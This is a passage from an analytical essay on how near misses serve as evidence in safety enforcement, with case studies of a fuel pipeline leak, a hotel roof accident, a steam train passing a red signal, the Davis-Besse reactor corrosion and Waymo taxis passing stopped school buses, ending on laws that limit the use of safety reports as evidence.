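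This is the same reasoning as counting a crane company's uneventful lifts alongside its near misses, and it can also work against a defendant. Harrington and Forlin (2008) note in *Child's play* that a previous similar accident can be relevant to whether a risk is real, and presumably a near miss can be too. If another child had landed badly the term before and a teacher had written to the headmaster about it, the headmaster would have lost two of his best arguments.

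A more recent case concerned a leak that did no harm. Exolum Pipeline System runs Britain's main fuel pipeline network. In March 2018 its managers suspected a leak at a temporary repair clamp in North Lincolnshire, on a pipe carrying petrol at about 55 times atmospheric pressure. They sent a team to dig down and check, without first lowering the pressure or switching the pipe to a less flammable fuel. The smell of petrol grew stronger as the team dug, and when they exposed the clamp, the project manager saw it dripping like a tap. Exolum evacuated the workers, and a jury later convicted the company under both section 2 and section 3.

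In *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024), Exolum asked for permission to appeal against its conviction. Its barristers argued that the risk had been hypothetical because the pipe had only dripped and nobody had identified anything nearby that could have ignited the petrol. The experts' joint report included a statement that, given the precautions and the actual leak, the workers had not faced a material risk of harm.

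One of the prosecution's experts said there had been a risk because, until the team uncovered the clamp, nobody knew how big the leak was, and more petrol could have escaped from the failed seal as they uncovered it. Another expert said a jet of petrol at that pressure would create a cloud of vapour, which a spark could turn into a fireball. Lady Justice Andrews wrote that it was "pure chance that the leak was not larger". The Court of Appeal held that the experts' evidence was enough for a jury and refused permission to appeal.

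The court reasoned much as the NRC's analysts do, though without numbers. It took the failed seal as given and gave the company no credit for the leak having stayed small. "Pure chance" may be a little strong, since Exolum's barristers argued when challenging the fine that a bigger leak would have made a noise and disturbed the ground, so the team would have noticed it earlier. Even so, the workers would have been standing close to the pipe when they noticed it.

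### What the defendant must prove

Section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the defendant to prove reasonable practicability. According to HSE's *Proving the offence*, another part of its enforcement guide, the employer must show that the cost of any further precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The risk depends partly on how likely harm was, so evidence of a near miss can change the result.

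Based on the earlier crane figures, an inspector would expect a company of unknown quality that makes 1,000 lifts a year to injure someone about once every 17 years. After one near miss in 100 lifts, the inspector would expect an injury about once every nine years. That increase in the estimated risk might mean that an inspection programme is no longer grossly disproportionate to it.

Criminal defendants do not usually have to prove anything, but the Court of Appeal accepted section 40 in 2002, partly because defendants in such cases did not face prison. Parliament later made prison possible for more safety offences, and Albion Chambers' *Regulatory Newsletter December 2010* (2010) suggested that the court's reasoning might no longer hold.

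By then the House of Lords had approved section 40 in *Chargot* for a different reason, which the legal blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes. Lord Hope compared employers with people accused under two other laws, and thought employers were more like traders in branded goods than people carrying drugs. Someone carrying drugs may not know what is in the bag, so it would be unfair to make that person prove ignorance, but a trader can reasonably take some care over where the goods came from. Lord Hope thought employers should likewise accept the general principles of safety and have the means to follow them. The comparison seems fair after a near miss, when the company usually knows more than anyone else about what failed and what it had done to prevent it.

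HSE tells its prosecutors to present evidence of reasonable precautions as part of their own case, rather than wait for the defence to raise the point, because they may not get another opportunity. This practice is called "advance rebuttal".

### What an earlier event can prove

Prosecutors also use near misses from before the event that led to the charge. These can help to prove that a risk existed, that the defendant knew or should have known about it, and that a precaution was available. In *LFH Moonfleet Manor Limited v R* (2025), earlier events at a hotel in Weymouth helped to prove all three.

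In March 2019, while the hotel was having its roof replaced, a clip fell from the scaffolding close to a path that guests used to reach the swimming pool. Later that month, staff had to direct guests away from an area where a crane was lifting heavy beams. Neither event injured anyone. In June, a slate weighing about 1.5 kilograms fell two storeys onto the same path and fractured a three-year-old girl's skull. A jury convicted the hotel's owner under section 3.

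In explaining the fine, the trial judge said the fallen clip underlined how obvious the risk was. The scaffolders and the site manager had also warned the hotel about people walking under the scaffolding, so the hotel could not claim ignorance. It had twice provided temporary routes through the building, but kept them temporary because it worried about inconveniencing residents. After the accident it set up an alternative route almost immediately, so it would have struggled to argue that doing so earlier was impracticable.

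A prosecutor needs different evidence for each of these points. To prove that a risk existed, the prosecutor only has to show that something could fall onto the path, whether or not the hotel's managers had heard about the clip. In *Exolum*, the Court of Appeal held that the existence of a risk is an objective fact, so it was irrelevant that senior managers had not expected to find a significant leak. Managers' knowledge matters more when they try to justify their precautions and when the judge decides the fine.

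A prosecutor may find that a foreman knew about a near miss but managers did not. StrategicRisk reported a civil case about a factory fire in which the High Court attributed junior employees' knowledge of a faulty safety device to the company, even though senior managers did not know about the fault. But the company was suing the device's manufacturer, so the decision is only an indication of how a criminal court might treat the foreman's knowledge.

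Evidence that a company took a precaution after a near miss shows that the precaution was possible, but not that the company should have taken it beforehand, because the near miss may have been the first sign of trouble. Exolum could rely less on this argument because its own policy was already to reduce the pressure and change the fuel whenever it suspected a leak.

The earlier event must resemble the later one in whatever respect the prosecutor is relying on. In 2016 thieves drilled into the same stretch of Exolum's pipeline. About 19,000 litres of biodiesel escaped in a fountain 30 feet high and soaked the woodland for some 50 metres around. No worn seal was involved, so the theft would have been poor evidence that repair clamps fail. When the Court of Appeal considered how much harm the 2018 excavation might have done, it cited the theft only to show how far fuel can spread from a hole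 in a pressurised pipe, whatever caused the hole.

### How a company's own report becomes evidence

The prosecutor's best evidence of an earlier event may be the company's own report of it. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that its contents are true. English criminal courts admit hearsay only under particular rules, but these make it easier to admit statements that harm the person who made them. The *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* defines a confession as any statement that is wholly or partly adverse to its maker, and generally allows the prosecution to use it. If the defence suggests that the confession was obtained by oppression, or in circumstances likely to make it unreliable, the prosecution must disprove this. The judge can also exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair.

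A report can therefore count as a confession even if its author was only filling in a form. If the crane owner's safety manager had authority to speak for the company and wrote to HSE that nobody had checked the pin since the spring, a prosecutor could use that statement against the company. A foreman's note in the site's near-miss book is harder to treat as the company's statement. But the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* allows business documents as evidence if the information in them came from someone who probably had personal knowledge of it. Legal privilege may protect an investigation report that the company prepared for its lawyers.

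The content of a company's report matters as much as its admissibility. A report that the jib fell at six in the morning is evidence only of a failure, unless it also records that the company had skipped its last two inspections, which is evidence of a breach.

### When failings at other sites count

If another pin had cracked on the same crane during the weeks covered by the charge, the prosecutor could present this as part of the facts of the offence. The rules are stricter if the prosecutor wants to use a failing at another site to suggest that the company is generally careless. The 2003 Act treats this as evidence of "bad character", which the prosecution can use only for certain purposes, such as showing propensity (a tendency to commit the kind of offence charged). The evidence must also concern an offence or other "reprehensible" behaviour, so a near miss that was nobody's fault does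 not qualify.

In *HSE v Evergreen Construction UK Limited* (2023), the Court of Appeal considered for the first time whether safety enforcement notices could be evidence of bad character. Materials had fallen and killed a worker while a lorry was being unloaded at a building site. At the trial, HSE told the jury about notices it had issued for unsafe work at height at two of Evergreen's other sites, in London and Essex, nine and six months before the death. The jury also saw photographs of the sites and letters in which Evergreen had proposed to fix the problems.

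The British Safety Council's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes the evidence as including "previous accidents". Green and Mallon (2023), in *Court of Appeal provides guidance on bad character evidence in H&S trials*, mention only dangerous conditions. Their account is probably the better one because Tim Green represented Evergreen. If they are right, the ruling is more useful to a prosecutor who has only near misses, because the jury heard about conditions that could have hurt people without hearing that anyone had been hurt.

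Evergreen argued that the notices were like fixed penalty notices, which people can pay without admitting guilt. The court considered the underlying facts. Evergreen had accepted the complaint and declared that it would put things right, and photographs showed unguarded excavations, so the evidence was more than an inspector's opinion. Two such failings close together could show a tendency to breach safety law when acting as main contractor.

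Evergreen also objected that the notices were irrelevant to the real dispute at the trial, which was whether it had been the main contractor. The court replied that HSE still had to prove that the work created a foreseeable risk, and that the earlier failings were relevant to this. As Green and Mallon point out, the company might have kept the notices out of evidence by formally agreeing that the work was unsafe and contesting only its own role.

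The reasoning in *Evergreen* could extend to a near miss that HSE never prosecuted, because the court did not require a conviction. It described the notices as evidence that Evergreen had committed similar offences before. But the prosecutor would have to prove misconduct as well as the event, which would be much easier if the company had admitted the misconduct. A crane owner who had written "we accept that we missed two inspections" after an earlier near miss would be in roughly Evergreen's position, unlike one who had reported only that a pin snapped.

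If the company disputes what happened, the judge may also refuse to let the jury hear about it, to avoid a second trial inside the first. The ruling therefore works most strongly against companies that have been candid. Green and Mallon suggest that a company replying to a notice might make the improvements while stating that it does not admit the alleged breaches. An inspector trying to find out what went wrong would learn less from such a reply.

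An earlier failing must also be similar enough to make the present charge more likely to be true. Green and Mallon's *Bad Character* (2021), an earlier guide by the same barristers, explains that judges consider whether the history establishes a tendency to commit offences of this kind, whether that tendency makes it more likely that the defendant committed this one, and whether using the history as evidence would be unjust or make the trial unfair. One earlier matter can be enough if it is strikingly similar. But a company's conviction under construction regulations might prove nothing about whether it protects workers from vibrating tools. In the crane case, missed inspections at another site would be useful evidence, but many reports of dropped spanners probably would not.

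### How a clean record helps the defence

A defendant can also rely on a lack of past misconduct. The judge may direct the jury that good character makes the defendant, whether a person or a company, less likely to have committed the offence. 2 Hare Court (2022) notes that judges may treat a defendant as having good character despite convictions that are old, minor and irrelevant. The judge gave Evergreen this direction even though the jury had heard about the notices, because judges have broad discretion when the evidence of misconduct does not come from convictions or cautions.

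In *Porter*, a clean record also helped to show that there was no real risk. Such a record is good evidence against a risk that would often cause harm, but much weaker evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose serious accidents at a site happen at random, on average once every three years and four months. The chance of ten years without one is then e⁻³, or about 5%. Ten clean years are therefore reasonable evidence that serious accidents are no more frequent than that, but very weak evidence about an explosion that would happen once in 50 years. If the record shows no near misses, the jury would also need to know that employees had been reporting them when they happened.

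### How ignored warnings affect the fine

After a conviction, the judge follows a guideline to set the fine. The guideline comes from the Sentencing Council, which issues guidelines to courts in England and Wales. The judge first assesses culpability. Examples of high culpability include failing to make appropriate changes after an earlier incident exposed a risk, and ignoring concerns raised by employees or others. Culpability is more likely to be low if there was no warning.

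The judge then assesses how serious the possible harm was and how likely, and this gives a harm category. Exolum's offence was in category 2, because the excavation carried a medium likelihood of death or serious injury. These are the guideline's starting points for that category:

| Culpability | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £100,000 | £9,000 |
| Medium | £600,000 | £54,000 |
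| High | £1,100,000 | £100,000 |
| Very high | £2,000,000 | £200,000 |

A near miss that changed the judge's assessment of culpability from low to high would therefore multiply the starting point by 11 for either size of company. The effect can be smaller. In the Moonfleet case, the judge found that the hotel had ignored warnings, but weighed this against other factors and settled on medium culpability.

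A company may be just as guilty after a near miss as after an accident, but it can expect a smaller fine. If the offence was a significant cause of injury, the judge must consider moving to a higher harm category, or well up within the existing one. For a large company with high culpability, moving from category 2 to category 1 raises the starting point for the fine from £1.1 million to £2.4 million.

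Reporting the event can also reduce the fine, especially if the authorities might not otherwise have discovered the offence. Exolum had reported its leak, as the law required, and had a good safety record and no previous convictions. The trial judge took £200,000 off the fine for these and other mitigating factors. The Court of Appeal thought that this was too little and that he had added too much for the number of workers at risk, so it reduced the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million.

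A conviction over a near miss can increase a later fine, because previous convictions are an aggravating factor. The British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* reports that the fitness company David Lloyd Leisure received a £2.55 million fine in 2023 after a three-year-old boy died in one of its swimming pools. The company had already paid a £330,000 fine over a near miss.

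### Incident records in American law

Incident records can matter even more in American workplace law, because the government has to prove points that section 40 leaves to a British employer. The *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Department of Labor must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible precaution would have removed or substantially reduced it. A company's own incident reports may supply the evidence that it recognised the hazard, which a British prosecutor can win without proving.

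Near misses helped prove a breach in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the water at SeaWorld's park in Orlando and killed her. SeaWorld argued that its training and safety rules had made close work with the whales safe, so there was no recognised hazard. The court disagreed by two votes to one.

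SeaWorld knew that Tilikum had been involved in killing a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991, and had special rules for working near him. Its reports also described whales lunging out of the water at trainers or pulling them in. These incidents happened while SeaWorld's safety rules were in force, so it knew that the rules had not removed the danger. Brancheau's death would have made it hard for SeaWorld to argue convincingly that trainers' earlier escapes proved the rules worked.

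The court also held that a company's safety rules could help prove that it recognised a hazard, but could not prove this on their own. This protects a careful employer from losing a case merely because it took precautions. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, thought that the department should not regulate the ordinary dangers of a sport or show, and compared close contact with whales to tackling in American football. His objection was about which risks the law should cover, so better incident records would not have resolved it.

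American vehicle safety law relies on counting failures. *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a decision of the same appeals court, concerned wheels that broke on the company's pickup trucks. General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal operation, without identifying what was wrong with the design, the metal or the manufacturing. Failures from overloading counted if the company could reasonably have foreseen the overloading, but failures from ordinary age and wear did not. The manufacturer could still try to prove that owners had misused the trucks in ways it could not have foreseen.

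The court required more than a negligible number of failures, and said that the threshold would depend on the failure rate, the rates for comparable parts and the importance of the part to safe driving. A wheel that broke on an empty road counted as much as one that broke in traffic, so the government did not have to show that every failure caused an injury. It did have to show separately that the defect affected safety, which is not difficult for a wheel. The method works well for products that sell by the thousand. An inspector with only one crane and one broken pin has no failure rate to compare, and must rely on an engineer's explanation of the crack.

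## Enforcement cases in which nobody was hurt

The crane example is hypothetical, so the evidence against the owner can be as strong as the argument requires. In real cases, regulators have to work with whatever evidence survives. They have still acted over a steam train, a petrol pipeline, a corroded nuclear reactor and a fleet of driverless taxis, each time because of events or conditions that had injured nobody.

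### A steam train at Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015, a steam train run by West Coast Railway Company passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett junction in Wiltshire. The locomotive had a Train Protection and Warning System, which should apply the emergency brake if the driver makes a mistake, but the driver had told a colleague to turn it off. According to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR, 2016), Britain's rail safety regulator, the train stopped almost 700 metres past the signal, across a busy junction on the Great Western main line.

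A high-speed train had gone through a minute earlier, according to *Members act in West Coast Railway safety failings case* (2016), an account by 6 Pump Court, a barristers' chambers with members in the case. A train at 125 miles an hour covers about two miles in a minute, so the two trains were never close to colliding. But the crew had disabled the safeguard that should have stopped them, and after that their safety depended largely on when the next train happened to be due.

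The risk was easy to prove because the signal was red, the braking system was off, and the train was standing across the junction. ORR charged the company under sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, the same sections that HSE would use against the crane's owner. ORR found that the company had no appropriate procedures, training or monitoring to prevent such misuse. This finding would have answered any argument that the company could not reasonably have stopped a driver with 40 years' experience from deliberately disabling a safety system.

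In October 2015, staff on another of the company's trains turned off the same system near Doncaster, as ORR noted while the prosecution was under way. That later incident cannot prove what managers knew in March, but it made it harder to blame everything on one driver.

The company pleaded guilty, and in June 2016 Swindon Crown Court fined it £200,000 and ordered it to pay £64,000 in costs. The driver received a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months, according to ORR's *Train operator fined for safety failings* (2016). SHP's *200k fine following west coast steam train near miss* adds that he had to do 80 hours of unpaid work.

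The case against the driver rested mostly on the near miss, while the case against the company rested on failings that the near miss revealed but that existed before the train set out. Because of the guilty plea, no jury had to decide how large the risk was.

### A leaking clamp in North Lincolnshire

Exolum, the pipeline company that sent workers to dig down to a leaking clamp in 2018, did contest its case, so the Court of Appeal judgment contains a much fuller account of the evidence. Exolum had fitted the clamp in December 2016 to seal a hole that thieves had drilled. The clamp's seal would degrade with time, and Exolum meant to replace the clamp within two years.

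On 7 March 2018 contractors found more fuel than usual in the groundwater, and a resident complained about the smell. A four-hour pressure test was inconclusive. The next day, managers decided to dig without lowering the pressure.

They had two good opportunities to change their minds on 9 March. At 10 am, contractors reported pure petrol in a vent pipe beside the clamp, but the digging began at about midday. At 1.18 pm, the project manager on site phoned to say a leak was very likely. His superiors told him to carry on, and the team dug by hand until they exposed the clamp. Exolum did not begin replacing the petrol in the pipe with diesel until 3 pm.

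At the pressure in the pipe that day, petrol would have escaped from an open hole at about 250 miles an hour. Nobody calculated how likely such a leak was. The trial judge came closest to an estimate by assessing the likelihood of death or serious injury as "medium".

Much of the evidence came from the people who had been at risk. The project manager filmed the leak. He had brought a replacement clamp, which the Court of Appeal took as a sign that he thought the old one might have failed. In its written plan for the job, which arrived at half past seven that morning, the contractor identified the risk of an explosion and said that Exolum should depressurise the pipe if it was leaking.

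Exolum called the work a "validation dig", meant to prove that there was no leak. The experts agreed that a validation dig checks defects found by an earlier survey of the pipe, and there had been no such survey. Exolum also argued that the only industry standard on digging near pipelines does not mention lowering the pressure, but that standard does not cover suspected leaks, which Exolum's own policy did.

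The legal basis was again sections 2 and 3. The final fine was £1.5 million, with £600,000 for endangering Exolum's own employees and £900,000 for endangering the contractors. The company also had to pay about £227,000 in prosecution costs. The trial judge at first considered Exolum's culpability medium because it had safety systems in place. He then raised it to high, largely because of what managers did on 9 March, and this change nearly doubled the starting point for the fine.

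The decision to keep digging therefore mattered more than the leak, but the leak still helped the prosecution. The Court of Appeal described the danger as that of excavating a pipeline that is "suspected to be and is, in fact, leaking". If the clamp had been sound, the managers would have been just as careless, but HSE would have found it harder to persuade a jury that the workers faced a real risk.

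### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a tube that passes through the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube came loose. The plant had shut down for an inspection about three weeks earlier, and no accident was under way. Reactor water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracks and corroded a cavity in the steel around the tube. Across about 16.5 square inches, roughly four inches by four, only a stainless steel lining was left to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water.

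Using precursor analysis, NRC (2004) staff estimated that the Davis-Besse plant had a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage during the year before the discovery, six times the threshold for a "significant" precursor. By 2004 the NRC had counted 18 such events since 1979, and only four had a higher estimated risk, including the Three Mile Island accident. The Davis-Besse estimate was preliminary, and it ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000 when the analysts varied their assumptions.

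A separate structural study by the NRC concluded that the reactor would probably have run safely for several more months, and that the lining would probably have withstood at least 125% of normal operating pressure. A defence lawyer would cite this study, while a prosecutor would cite the 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The two findings are compatible, because a 6 in 1,000 chance of damage still means that the core would very probably have survived.

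The estimate also covered two faults that the company reported later in 2002. After a leak, debris could have blocked the intake that collects spilled cooling water for reuse, and could have damaged the pumps that return it to the reactor. NRC inspectors had graded the three faults separately as red, yellow and white, but the precursor analysts considered them together, which produced a much higher risk estimate.

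EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports the NRC's Martin Virgilio's view that the plant's safety systems would have averted a disaster if they had been working properly. But the intake and the pumps were among those systems and might not have worked. The concrete containment building was unaffected, so core damage would not necessarily have released radioactivity.

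The NRC could establish a breach without proving any of this. The plant's operating rules prohibited running the reactor with any leak through the boundary that contains its high-pressure water. The operator, FirstEnergy, had restarted the plant in May 2000 with heavy deposits of boric acid on the reactor lid, a sign of such a leak, and run it until February 2002.

The size of the risk did affect the penalty. NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) explains that the agency does not usually consider a fine for faults that it grades by risk unless they have had actual consequences. It made an exception because the finding was red and the company had performed particularly badly. It could have demanded about $75 million for the leak alone, but proposed $5 million, partly because the long shutdown had already cost the company a great deal. The total came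 to $5.45 million:

| What the company did | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ran the reactor with the leak | $5,000,000 |
| Restarted it without finding and correcting the cause of the deposits | $110,000 |
| Did not fully clean and inspect the lid | $110,000 |
| Kept records stating that staff had cleaned and inspected all of it | $110,000 |
| Gave the NRC incomplete and inaccurate answers in 2001 | $120,000 |

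By this count, the false records and answers cost FirstEnergy $230,000. The larger penalty for deception came in January 2006, when the company agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community service projects so that prosecutors would defer a criminal case, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. They had wanted to persuade the agency that the plant could safely run past the end of 2001, the date by which the NRC wanted the tubes inspected.

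The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) confirms that this sum came on top of the $5.45 million the company had already paid. FirstEnergy therefore paid about $28.2 million for misleading the regulator, more than five times the $5.2 million it paid for the leak and the poor maintenance behind it.

The two kinds of wrongdoing are hard to separate completely because the deception prolonged the danger. According to NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. The agency also banned an engineer from nuclear work for five years over the false records. The smaller figure is the better one to cite when using Davis-Besse as a case of heavy punishment for a near miss.

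Corrosion also led to a more recent British case, but this time the structure gave way. In November 2022 part of a large steel tower collapsed at Esso's Fawley refinery in Hampshire and ruptured some pipework. About 2,400 kilograms of liquefied petroleum gas escaped, nearly five times the amount that makes such a release reportable. HSE's *Esso fined £1 million after major gas leak at Fawley refinery* reports that the company had not dealt with long-standing corrosion and that workers were at risk of serious injury and burns. Neglected corrosion was central to both cases, though in Esso's the regulator could also point to escaped gas.

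### Waymo's taxis and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its far side, passing close to children who were getting off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a single event, in which a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no crashes and no injuries. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

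NHTSA's inference was sound, even though high mileage usually makes a single failure less alarming, as a large number of lifts does for a crane company. It was sound because it concerned the number of failures, not the rate per mile. Every car ran the same software, so whatever went wrong in Atlanta could go wrong elsewhere.

The agency was right. The Georgia incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the footage from its own buses. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In the closest call described in the district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a student had just crossed in front of a taxi and was still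 in the road when it drove on.

Five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The district's police chief told reporters that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

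Waymo explained the fault in the recall report it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could register itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

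The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It accepted that driving past a stopped bus could increase the risk of a collision, but pointed out that the sensors for detecting pedestrians had still been working. In effect, Waymo was arguing that another barrier remained. An analyst judging how much protection that barrier gave would want to know how often the cars fail to avoid a child who steps out from behind a bus, but Waymo's filing does not include that figure.

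NHTSA had the power to ask for more. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, it demanded video of every incident, an explanation of what the software had done, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That last figure is equivalent to the crane company's total number of lifts. A company that refuses to answer such a request can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

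The recall carried no fine. American law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would file a recall for any software fix. Waymo had finished updating the cars by then, so no vehicle had to go to a garage. The recall added a public admission of a defect and the date by which Waymo said it had fixed it.

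On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, shows that the new software could not have prevented this incident by itself, because a person had made the mistake.

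Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo had considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. The comparison is fair for judging the overall danger to children, but it is less helpful to Waymo on the question of a defect. A fault in Waymo's software or remote assistance can affect thousands of cars, while one careless driver in Austin is little evidence of how other people drive.

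In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, and adds that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing.

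Without the total number of incidents, knowing that most came after Waymo's update doesn't show that the update failed to help. Austin's schools had been open for about 13 weeks when Waymo finished it. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, there were about 35 school weeks afterwards. If the update had halved the weekly rate from two incidents to one, there would have been 26 incidents before it and 35 after it, so most would still have come afterwards. The later incidents do show that the problem had not gone away, which is enough to justify an inquiry.

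Meanwhile, regulators had found other near misses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, one because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and the other because they drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo listed eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which involved a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nonetheless called the company's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it from the state's freeways because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

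Repetition mattered far more in the Waymo cases than in the other three. The cars kept doing the same thing on the road, and those events were the evidence of a defect, so NHTSA and the California regulator did not have to find a manager who had ignored a warning.

### Why these cases could be proved

Each of these cases left physical evidence or a recording that investigators could examine. At Davis-Besse, the physical evidence was more reliable than the plant's records, which stated that staff had cleaned and inspected the entire lid. Austin's footage came from cameras that the district had fitted to its buses to catch drivers who failed to stop. Neither the company nor the regulator would have discovered so many violations from the bus drivers' reports.

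Fixed rules helped regulators even more. A train must stop at a red signal, a reactor must not run with a leak through its pressure boundary, and a car must wait for a school bus. Once a regulator has proved that a company broke such a rule, it can put off most of the argument about probability until it decides on the penalty or remedy. The drawback is that a trivial breach, such as stopping a train one metre past a red signal, breaks the rule just as a dangerous one does.

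West Coast Railway pleaded guilty, FirstEnergy did not contest the red finding, and Waymo filed a recall. Exolum, whose clearest standard was its own internal policy, went to trial and then to the Court of Appeal, where the two sides disputed whether there had been any real risk. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and companies have other reasons to settle, but we would expect this difference if fixed rules make risk easier to prove.

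These are also cases that regulators chose to pursue and publicise, which makes near misses look like better evidence than they usually are. Inspectors do not normally publicise a near miss when they find no damage and close the file, and many near misses never reach an inspector. If nobody had filmed the taxi in Atlanta, the Austin district might never have looked at its own footage and found the 19 violations.

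The NRC is a partial exception because it publishes accident precursors whether or not anyone was to blame. Its records show how unusual the Davis-Besse fine was, since the agency seldom fines a company for a risk that caused no harm. Most regulators publish no comparable list. A prosecutor with a near miss that left no trace and broke no fixed rule will find few precedents, and cannot tell whether such cases fail or nobody brings them.

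## Laws that limit the use of safety reports as evidence

A prosecutor can use a company's own near-miss report against it, so the crane owner's safety manager may hesitate to tell HSE that nobody had checked the pin since the spring. Lawmakers who want to encourage candid reports and also punish dangerous companies have to decide whether anyone may use a report against the person or company that made it. A legal rule that limits such use is called a use restriction.

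Lawmakers also have to decide whether investigators may prove the same facts by other means. Suppose a statute keeps the manager's report out of court, but investigators can still find the cracked pin and the inspection log, which has no entry since April. Reporting laws generally leave such evidence available, because otherwise a company could protect its worst records by sending copies to the regulator. Evidence that an inspector would never have found without the report is harder to deal with, and many of these laws do not address it clearly. Lawmakers now face the same decisions about AI incident reports, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) notes may be relevant to deciding who is liable.

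### Reports that prosecutors can use

RIDDOR does not restrict how reports made under it can be used. HSE can use a report as a reason to investigate and later as evidence, subject to the ordinary rules on confessions, hearsay and fairness. Clare and Elvin (2016), two solicitors, warn employers in their guide *Health and safety* that a RIDDOR report could contain self-incriminating evidence, and suggest taking legal advice on the report if a regulator is likely to become involved.

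The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives more protection to someone who answers an inspector's questions. Section 20 allows an inspector to require anyone who may have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. Under section 20(7), those answers are not admissible against that person, or their spouse or civil partner, "in any proceedings", with no exception for serious cases.

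The same statement can therefore be admissible or inadmissible depending on how HSE obtained it. If the crane owner is a sole trader who writes on the RIDDOR form that he skipped two inspections, the prosecutor can use that admission against him. The prosecutor cannot do so if he made the admission only because an inspector required him to answer. Section 20(7) does not protect him if he chooses to answer an inspector's question, because it covers only answers that an inspector has required. HSE's *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers* reminds inspectors that they may be able to get the information they need voluntarily.

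Section 20(7) protects the person who answered, but on its wording a prosecutor could still use a manager's compelled answer against the company that employs him, if the hearsay rules allowed it. It also doesn't cover documents. An inspector can demand the inspection log under the same section, and the company can withhold it only if it is legally privileged.

On its form, HSE asks for the time, place and type of event, but also about the part people played and what the company has done to prevent a repetition. The last two questions invite the sort of answer that section 20(7) would protect in an interview. They weaken an argument Parliament might make for treating reports and interviews differently, which is that a report states what happened, whereas an inspector can ask whose fault it was.

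### Why a company cannot simply refuse to report

People suspected of a crime can usually decline to answer questions that might incriminate them. In *Triplex Safety Glass v Lancegaye Safety Glass* (1939), the Court of Appeal accepted that a British company can claim this privilege too. But Parliament can remove the privilege by statute, and the courts may infer that it meant to do so even if the statute does not mention the privilege.

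In *R v Hertfordshire County Council, ex parte Green Environmental Industries* (2000), the House of Lords held that a company had to answer a council's questions without any promise that the answers would not be used in a prosecution. The council had found clinical waste on unlicensed sites and used a statutory power to demand information from the company responsible, which refused to answer without such a promise. The Lords reasoned that the power existed to protect the public from dangerous waste and would be of little use if the people who knew most could stay silent. If the council did prosecute, the trial judge could decide whether using the answers would be unfair.

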